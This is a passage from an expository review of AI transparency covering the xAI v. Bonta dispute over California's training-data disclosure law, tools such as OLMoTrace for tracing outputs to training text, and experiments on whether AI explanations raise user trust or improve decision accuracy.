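The trade-secret claim starts from the large sums developers spend on finding and selecting data. xAI contends that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. Sokhansanj thinks the claim could be stronger because the law applies to models released as far back as 2022, whose developers could not have known about the duty when they chose their data.

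The weakness in xAI's argument is that it has to show that the law requires it to disclose secret information. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general statements, and if California accepts those, xAI would need to explain why its own would reveal more. xAI has also made comparable disclosures in Europe. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published under the company's new name and updated for Grok 4.6, mentions posts from X, anonymised records from the coding tool Cursor, and crawling from January 2024 to June 2026. It doesn't list the crawled websites, which may well be what the company most wants to protect.

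The argument about speech is over how strictly courts should review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replies that the law concerns facts that help consumers choose between products. It calls this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts review rules on commercial speech less strictly. Sokhansanj warns that if xAI's narrower view of compulsory disclosure prevailed, it could also threaten rules on financial, environmental and health information.

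Several organisations have supported the public's interest in knowing what data AI systems are trained on. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control the information about systems that are becoming part of people's online lives, and that users need this information to make informed decisions. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* adds that removing certain material from training data may be the best protection against misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether developers have done so. But AB 2013 requires only general information about data cleaning and its purpose, so a developer could comply without mentioning weapons.

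California's defence depends partly on how little the law requires. Its lawyers stress that high-level descriptions are enough and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Requiring named datasets would be more useful to the public but would also give xAI a stronger case.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction that would have suspended enforcement against it while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns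 only the injunction. The main case is on hold, and the law remains in force.

### Why readers cannot check a statement

A reader can test a claim only if it rules something out. "Some of our data may include personal information" rules out very little, because it would be true of almost any large collection of web pages. A more specific claim could be tested, but the reader would need the data, which most leading developers keep private. The reader can't check the claim against the finished model instead, because the model consists of weights and contains no list of the documents used.

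The AI Office can examine whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking individual works. The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular website, but this is voluntary.

Outsiders can at least compare a company's statements with one another. OpenAI tells Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU summary it says that crawling for GPT-6 Astra began in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Both could be true if the earlier pages came from someone else's archive. But the EU form has a separate section for public archives such as Common Crawl, so readers can't tell whether that is the explanation.

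Website owners can find a crawler's name in their visitor logs and learn that it collected a page, but not whether a model trained on that page. Researchers have also tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, for instance by measuring how well it predicts the next word. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that such tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. A model reciting a long and unusual passage is much stronger evidence, but models never recite most of their training text.

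Publishing the training data allows far better checks. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched several open collections and found that about half the documents in two of them were duplicates. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images, included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and its publisher took it offline. Outsiders might not have discovered similar material in a company's private dataset.

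Publishing training data can spread personal information and illegal material further, and a company that relies on licensed books may have no right to republish them. Publication also doesn't prove that the developer used exactly that version of the data and nothing else, although others can retrain a small model on it and compare the results.

### Matching an output to training text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, publishes both its OLMo language models and their training data. Its tool OLMoTrace lets users search those data for passages that match a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *OLMoTrace*:

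1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which are generally long ones with rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the user's question and the answer.

A prebuilt index lets the tool search trillions of tokens in seconds. The user sees the matching words highlighted in the answer, with the documents beside them.

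Finding a match proves that the text was in the training data. It does not prove that the model answered as it did because of that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it this way. A document's causal effect is the difference between two models:

effect of document *d* = *P*(answer, trained on all the data) − *P*(answer, trained on all the data except *d*)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives the answer. Suppose 500 web pages state that a certain bank has its head office in Lyon, and a model trained on all of them gives this answer 98% of the time. Without any one of the pages, the figure would probably still be 98%, so each page has an effect of about zero. Without all 500 it might fall to 3%. OLMoTrace could show the user ten of these pages, although none of them made a difference on its own.

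A document can also affect an answer even if the two share no wording. The model may have learned a fact from a paraphrase or a page in another language, which a search for exact matches would miss. So the answer may still come from the training data even if OLMoTrace finds no match.

Measuring each training document's effect on an output directly would mean retraining the model without that document, which is far too expensive for a large model. Training data attribution methods estimate the effect instead. One approach uses gradients to calculate how giving a document slightly more weight during training would have changed the output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied such a method to models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2023 and found that, for larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the output rather than exact words.

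Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary text search with their own attribution method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Text search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the attribution method was better at finding passages that influenced the model's prediction. The document that best supports an answer is therefore often not the one that most influenced it.

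The supporting document may be more useful to a user who wants to know whether an answer is true. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how long they have to contest a refused loan can open the document and check which country's law it describes.

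## Experiments on whether a partial explanation raises confidence

Researchers test whether a partial explanation makes people more confident by showing it to some people but not others and comparing the trust or confidence they report. A few general sentences of explanation raised trust in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others, and extra information sometimes lowered trust or confidence.

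### A lower grade than expected

Participants in these experiments usually have little at stake, but the learners in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) were taking an online course in which certificates depended on grades. The idea for the study came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor calmed the students by announcing a statistical correction, then upset them again by showing them the original grades alongside the corrected ones.

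On the online course, each learner submitted an essay, graded it, and received grades from several other learners. An algorithm combined these peer grades into a final grade, correcting for graders who were unusually harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to three versions of the results page:

- 39 learners saw the final grade and one sentence, which called it "the grade you received from your peers" and did not mention the correction.
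- 34 learners saw a general explanation. It stated that a statistical procedure had "adjusted" the peer grades "for their bias and accuracy in grading".
- 30 learners saw this explanation, the individual peer grades, and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and how accurate the grading was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Their trust score was the average of the four answers, on a scale from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

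| What learners saw | Mean trust, disappointed learners | Mean trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and general explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, general explanation and raw peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information had no statistically significant overall effect on trust (p = 0.42). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the value is below 0.05. The effect depended on whether learners were disappointed with their grade (p = 0.035). Those who got roughly the grade they expected showed no reliable change in trust with either explanation.

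Disappointed learners who saw the general explanation trusted the system as much as the other learners in their group did. This was partly because the other learners' average trust was lower than in the grade-only group, although that difference may be chance. Kizilcec did not separately test the rise in disappointed learners' trust from 3.02 with the grade only to 3.72 with the general explanation. The published statistics imply that about 20 learners were disappointed in the grade-only group and about 15 in the group with raw grades. If about 17 were disappointed in the general-explanation group, a rough calculation gives p = 0.08 for the rise and p = 0.03 for the drop from 3.72 to 2.77 with raw grades. The evidence that raw grades lowered trust is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the general explanation raised it.

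The general explanation also gave people who had just received a low grade a reason to accept the grade, as well as information, by telling them that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders. Kizilcec acknowledges that presenting the method as fair may be necessary for a positive response. A bank could test this by telling some refused applicants that its model "compares your income and debts with those of earlier borrowers", and others that it does so "to treat every applicant consistently". If only the second statement raised trust, the reassurance would have caused the increase, not the information.

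Kizilcec offers two possible reasons for the effect of the raw grades. They may have confused learners, who rated their own understanding lower than those given only the general explanation did. Or they may have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result. Unlike the general explanation, the raw grades concerned the learner's own case, so the experiment can't show that a longer general explanation would have had the same effect.

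### Explanations with no content

People might simply like being given a reason, whatever it contains. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

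In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT, in groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. The placebic version asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real explanations mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

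Two of the ten people who got no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they treat these results only as a tendency because the groups were so small.

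The placebic text also had some content, since it included the claim that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people who chose the salad said they did so because they wanted the best result for the mother. The group without explanations did not see this claim, so some of the added trust may have come from the claim that the recommendation was good.

A stricter placebo explanation had no detectable effect on schoolchildren's trust. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert had 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 use Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. One group was told only that Wiski recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Their answers did not differ significantly from those of pupils who got no explanation, and their median ratings of the site's competence and integrity were the lowest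 of the three groups. Pupils who got a real explanation, which gave the number of attempts they would probably need and a chart of other pupils' attempts, had higher overall trust scores than either of the other groups.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report the largest of the placebo experiments that gave participants a task to learn. They measured satisfaction instead of trust. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a state pension. All participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. For someone who should claim at 70, the placebo explanation was that this "produces the most benefits in the long run". The useful explanation was that the person would live long and so gain from higher monthly payments.

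Participants were equally satisfied with the AI helper, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were useful or placebic. But those given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those given none, though Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be. Participants who did better in a later test tended to be more satisfied with the session.

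The apparent source of an explanation may also matter. For *In AI We Trust?* (2021), Liu showed 491 people a website that supposedly used AI to detect fake news or assess personality. Some read that people had written its rules, and others read that a machine had learned them. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust overall. According to Shymanski and colleagues, though, placebic explanations, which give no real information, did so only when participants attributed them to people.

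The content of an explanation can also lower users' confidence in a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, even though they could see how often the classifier was right. Similarly, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations did not raise trust in any of the classifiers tested and lowered it for the most accurate one. These explanations were visibly odd, whereas a placebic explanation contains nothing for users to object to.

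The claim that an explanation's form alone raises trust is therefore weak. Its clearest support comes from an experiment with ten people per group and a text that praised the recommendation. The results do show that researchers need a placebo group as well as a group given no explanation to establish that users trusted the system more because of the explanation's content.

### How true and how complete an explanation should be

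An explanation can be partial because it leaves things out, or simple because it misdescribes the system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied soundness and completeness separately. They call an explanation sound if each part of it is true of the system, which is close to faithfulness, and complete if it covers the whole system. If a model uses both debts and income, "Your debts lowered your score" can be sound but incomplete, while "We looked only at your debts" is unsound.

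The researchers built a working music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 people. It picked songs by combining 100 decision trees, which are sequences of yes/no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The most sound explanations showed a sample of these trees. A less sound version showed one tree that approximated them, and the least sound version gave a single feature as the reason for each song. To vary completeness, the researchers changed how many similar listeners they showed, and included or left out the system's certainty and a diagram of the whole process.

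Seventeen people without a background in computer science each saw one of four combinations on paper while listening to up to eight recommended songs.

| Soundness | Completeness | Trust in the explanations | Understanding of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Highest | Best, with three of the top four scores |
| High | Low | In between | Among the worst |
| Medium | Medium | In between | Mostly low |
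| Low | High | Lowest, with the three lowest scores | Second best on average |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to be the best compromise, but neither prediction was correct. The single-feature explanations, which resembled the short ones in commercial products, aroused suspicion. One participant said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

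Participants given sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more than those given single-feature explanations trusted theirs, but they learned little about how the system worked. If this held more widely, omissions would harm trust less than errors, but people would trust the explanations without understanding much about the system. Each group had only four or five people, so the experiment can only suggest this. It also measured whether participants believed the explanations, not whether they trusted the recommender. People who understood the system better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

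Overload still occurs, but it seems to depend on how information is presented as well as how much there is. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open further details at their own pace took in more content than those who saw a summary, and found it about as easy to handle. Those shown all the details at once were overloaded. Kizilcec's learners also got everything on one page, so linking to the raw grades might have done less harm than displaying them there.

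### Three measurements of decision confidence

The experiments so far measured trust or satisfaction. Three from 2026 also asked users how sure they were of their own decisions.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 puzzles, each a visual pattern with a missing panel to find. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap of the picture. They could revise their answer and rating each time.

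| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy considerably but barely changed confidence, while the explanation raised confidence by 0.20 points (p = 0.010) and did not improve accuracy. This is the clearest evidence among the three that an explanation can make people more confident in a decision without making the decision better.

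The rise is small, however, and some of it could come from the extra time to think, because Cohen and colleagues had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation. Confidence did not rise at the second look, which counts against this. But participants also saw the AI's answer at that stage, and it must often have contradicted the answers of those who had been wrong most of the time. That could have cancelled out a gain from thinking longer.

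Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no significant rise in confidence among 208 people who checked factual claims with an AI system. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also got reasons for the verdict, and another got reasons for the system's certainty or doubt. Mean confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.70 in the first group, 5.78 in the second and 5.78 in the control group (p = 0.652). Trust did not differ significantly either. The two statistics reported for the trust test are inconsistent, but neither would be significant.

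The control group also got a text, a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty, so the experiment compared real explanations with something close to a placebic one. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Participants rated real explanations as more helpful than the repeated verdict, so they noticed the difference even though their confidence was the same.

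In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff who knew scheduling from their work, 12 of them ward managers or their deputies, to try a system that suggests changes to nurses' shifts. Each person judged six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

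Mean confidence was 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without (p = 0.890). Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without (p = 0.729). Neither difference was statistically significant. In interviews, 11 participants described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and several connected them with greater trust, but the trust questionnaire showed no significant change. Three participants had not noticed the explanations. With a sample of 16, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large effect, so it does not rule out a rise like the one in the puzzle experiment.

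The same staff did become less confident when Rollwagen and colleagues added a shaded band showing the uncertainty in forecasts of staffing needs. Mean confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 (p = 0.006). Many participants misread the band, thinking uncertainty was greatest where the band was highest rather than widest. Lower confidence would be appropriate if the forecasts were unreliable, but these users often couldn't tell which days' forecasts were uncertain.

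### Reasons for the differences

Kizilcec suggests that earlier studies conflicted because they rarely considered users' expectations. People who get the result they expect have no reason to study an explanation, while disappointed people look for one. This fits the nutrition app, which recommended a food the mother disliked. It also fits *Trust Me on This* (2026), an experiment on answers that an AI system writes from retrieved documents. Some participants in that experiment ignored the explanations because they felt sure of their own knowledge.

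But disappointment does not seem necessary, since real explanations raised the pupils' trust scores even though a recommended mathematics exercise is unlikely to upset anyone. In the fact-checking experiment, explanations did not raise confidence even when the AI was wrong, although participants may not have found the wrong verdicts surprising. The puzzle experiment could provide a better test, because Cohen and colleagues recorded what participants thought before they saw the AI's answer. The data are published, so anyone can check whether explanations raised confidence more when participants had disagreed with the AI.

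Another possible reason is that explanations replace other ways of checking. In the fact-checking experiment, people who got explanations opened fewer documents than the control group and were just as confident. Eye tracking showed a similar change among the hospital staff. With explanations, the median share of viewing time they spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, and the share spent on the AI's suggestions rose from 19% to 24%. An explanation may therefore let users reach the same confidence with less checking, which a confidence rating can't show. The puzzles came with no documents or plan to consult, so the explanation was the only new information at the last stage.

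Confidence also had more room to rise in the puzzle experiment. With each scale converted to run from 0 to 100, participants' confidence in that experiment was 65 just before they saw the explanation. Without explanations, the fact-checkers averaged 80 and the hospital staff 78.

The results also depend on which questions were asked. The pupils' trust score included how transparent they found the site and whether they would return to it. An explanation almost inevitably makes a site seem more transparent, so part of the rise came from how trust was measured. Ratings of the site's competence also rose, but answers to a single direct question about trust did not rise significantly. Kizilcec's score has a similar weakness because one of its four questions was about understanding. However, that question alone is unlikely to explain the 0.70 rise in the average, because answers to it would have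 had to rise by 2.8 points while the other three stayed the same.

Some of the positive results come from designs that cannot separate the effect of the explanation from other influences. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that trust rose with every format tried. With explanations in the form of rules, for example, the total score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. But the study compared users with their own starting scores, and their sense of familiarity with the system also rose, so practice may have contributed. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, used loan approvals and found mean trust of 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with one that users could question. Only 15 people were divided among four conditions, so one or two unusually trusting participants could have produced much of the gap.

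In most of these experiments, participants also give their ratings soon after reading the explanation, when they have had little chance to discover what it left out. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chromik and others gave people partial explanations of single outputs. The participants believed they understood the system, but rated their understanding lower after they had to answer questions about it. A loan officer who rates one short explanation right after reading it may likewise overestimate how well they understand the system.

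## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

People can feel sure of a decision even when they have followed a wrong answer from the AI, so researchers test decisions directly. They give people tasks with known answers, make sure the AI gets some of them wrong, and count how often people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Early experiments found that explanations made people agree with the AI more but did not help them notice its mistakes. Later experiments have found exceptions, mostly in tasks where users could check the explanation against something else.

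### More agreement, same accuracy

By 2020 several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people judged 51% of the reviews correctly on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone judged 87% correctly, so people would have done better still by always following it. The explanations may only have persuaded people, like the sceptical user in the worked example, to follow the AI more often.

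Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the LSAT questions.

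On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People with the AI's help reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes unaided.

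The certainty figure was also hard to improve on. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews with the lowest certainty figures. The figure therefore already gave users a good indication of which reviews to read more carefully.

Being able to read a model directly may not help people catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants were asked to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

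People who saw the formula of a two-feature model were best at guessing what price the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. For the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not, although the formula showed why it was wrong.

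Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual layouts, the gap between the two groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments, though comparing groups across experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing them within one.

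### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) interpret these disappointing results differently. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that didn't make checking easier. For instance, checking an explanation of an answer about a text can take as long as reading the text.

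One set of studies used mazes to test whether explanations improve decisions. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

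Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where tracing a path is far quicker than finding one. It made no difference in 10 by 10 mazes, which people could solve easily, or in 25 by 25 mazes, where the researchers had expected it to reduce over-reliance.

Further studies varied how hard the explanations were to check and how much a correct answer paid. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a coloured path rather than a written list of turns ("left, up, right"). It also fell when a correct answer paid more.

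A loan officer faces a similar choice. Suppose the bank's scoring model is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and each mistake the officer catches saves the bank €1,000. A check that catches every mistake is worth an average of €50 per application. If the check takes an hour and costs €60, following the score is the better choice. If an explanation cuts the check to ten minutes and €10, the check is worth more than it costs. If the model is wrong in 25 cases out of 100 for some group of applicants, a check is worth €250, which is more than it costs even without an explanation.

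This account explains why the same kind of explanation can fail in one task and work in another. But the highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because users can trace it to check whether the answer is right, whereas a loan officer can check every bar of a SHAP chart and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

### Making users think first

People may also skip a check that takes little effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that users rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is. They tested "cognitive forcing", designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer.

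The 199 participants were asked to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The simple designs showed participants its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

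The table shows how well participants picked out the ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues do not report results for questions the AI got right, but these figures can be estimated from the other rows, since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions.

| Result | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
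| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (derived) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but total accuracy hardly changed, probably because participants also followed the AI slightly less when it was right. Even with forcing, they did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A hospital might be willing to reject a few more correct suggestions to avoid following a dangerous one.

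All the groups with AI help got explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of making people think, not the effect of explanations. Companies may be reluctant to use designs that force people to think, because participants found them more complex. Participants with more trust in the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong.

People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For the other participants, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. The two groups improved about equally at the simpler task of choosing the right ingredient.

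### An experiment with language-model explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers in fluent text, which may persuade people more than highlighted words do. Palod and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 125 high-school graduates, who judged whether an AI system's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were correct. The problems came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They earned an extra $0.25 for each correct judgement.

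Each participant saw eight problems, of which the AI had answered four correctly and four wrongly. The answers came from DeepSeek R1. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
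- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it.

The share of wrong answers that participants accepted follows from two other figures. Half of the answers were right, so a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. In percentages, this gives

wrong answers accepted = 100 − 2 × accuracy + right answers accepted.

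For the group that saw only the answer, the result is 100 − 107.6 + 60.9, or about 53%.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% |

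Palod and colleagues also report the last column directly, and their figures differ from those in the table by about a point at most. By their figures, people accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation and 54.0% with the trace, so even the direction of that small difference is uncertain.

They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this conclusion about the trace. A merely persuasive explanation, like the one in the worked example, leads people to accept similar shares of the right and wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. Compared with the answer alone, the trace led participants to accept about 39% of the right answers they would otherwise have rejected, but only 4% of the wrong ones. Participants who saw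 the trace were also exactly as accurate as those who saw the two-sided explanation.

The description fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, because people who saw that explanation accepted wrong answers most often. They were still more accurate than people who saw only the answer.

The paper's own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also suggests that the explanations helped. It was highest, at 47.3%, for the group with no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% for the other groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. But the participants in the other groups had the same limited knowledge, and their false trust was lower.

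None of these differences is firmly established. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to roughly 14 points between two percentages near 50%. The largest gap for wrong answers, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, is about 11 points. The clearest result is the trace's effect on right answers, a rise of 15 points, but even this is only suggestive because every participant made several judgements and half of those judgements concerned the same four problems.

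Participants rated the trace as helpful for 56.5% of the answers and the one-sided explanation as helpful for 83%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A confused trace may therefore have served as a warning, whether or not it faithfully recorded the model's calculation, and users would lose that warning if the model wrote a polished defence of every answer.

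### Arguments for and against

Showing both sides of a case, an obvious remedy for one-sided persuasion, gave mixed results in earlier, larger experiments. In Palod and colleagues' experiment it produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the drop from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

Bansal and colleagues tested a system that, for some participants, highlighted both the words that made a review seem positive and those that made it seem negative. In a small pilot study, this led to less over-reliance than highlighting only one side, but overall accuracy was slightly lower. In the main experiments, accuracy did not differ significantly.

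They also tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, as intended, but their decisions did not improve significantly. In each set, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was less certain about. Making people more suspicious in general can therefore lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones, unless the arguments also help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

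### Something to check against

Cohen and colleagues found a much larger benefit from explanations in an experiment with LSAT questions. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
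| Explanation from a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Students who saw them were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, although they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

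Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the visual puzzles they had used to study confidence. The 100 students, in five groups, scored 25% without AI and between 54% and 61% with it, but no form of explanation raised scores significantly above those with the AI's answer alone. Students given a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest of any group, though that difference could be due to chance.

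A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains the text the argument depends on. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage and notice when a conclusion doesn't follow. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate it back into shapes and positions. But the experiments also used different AI models, and each group had only 20 people, so the type of task may not fully explain the contrast.

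For an explanation to help people catch an AI's error, the error must also be visible in the explanation. In the maze experiment, every wrong path crossed a wall. For Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A good argument for a wrong answer gives readers few signs of the error, and these explanations lowered participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong.

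Explanations that cite specific evidence seem to help people who know the subject well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. For each part of a bonus question, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82% of the time. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

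In one round, an AI system gave the same answer as the players and reported 95% certainty. A second system gave a different answer and reported 80% certainty, but cited the text of the question. A player found this citation more convincing, and the team switched to the second system's answer, which was correct.

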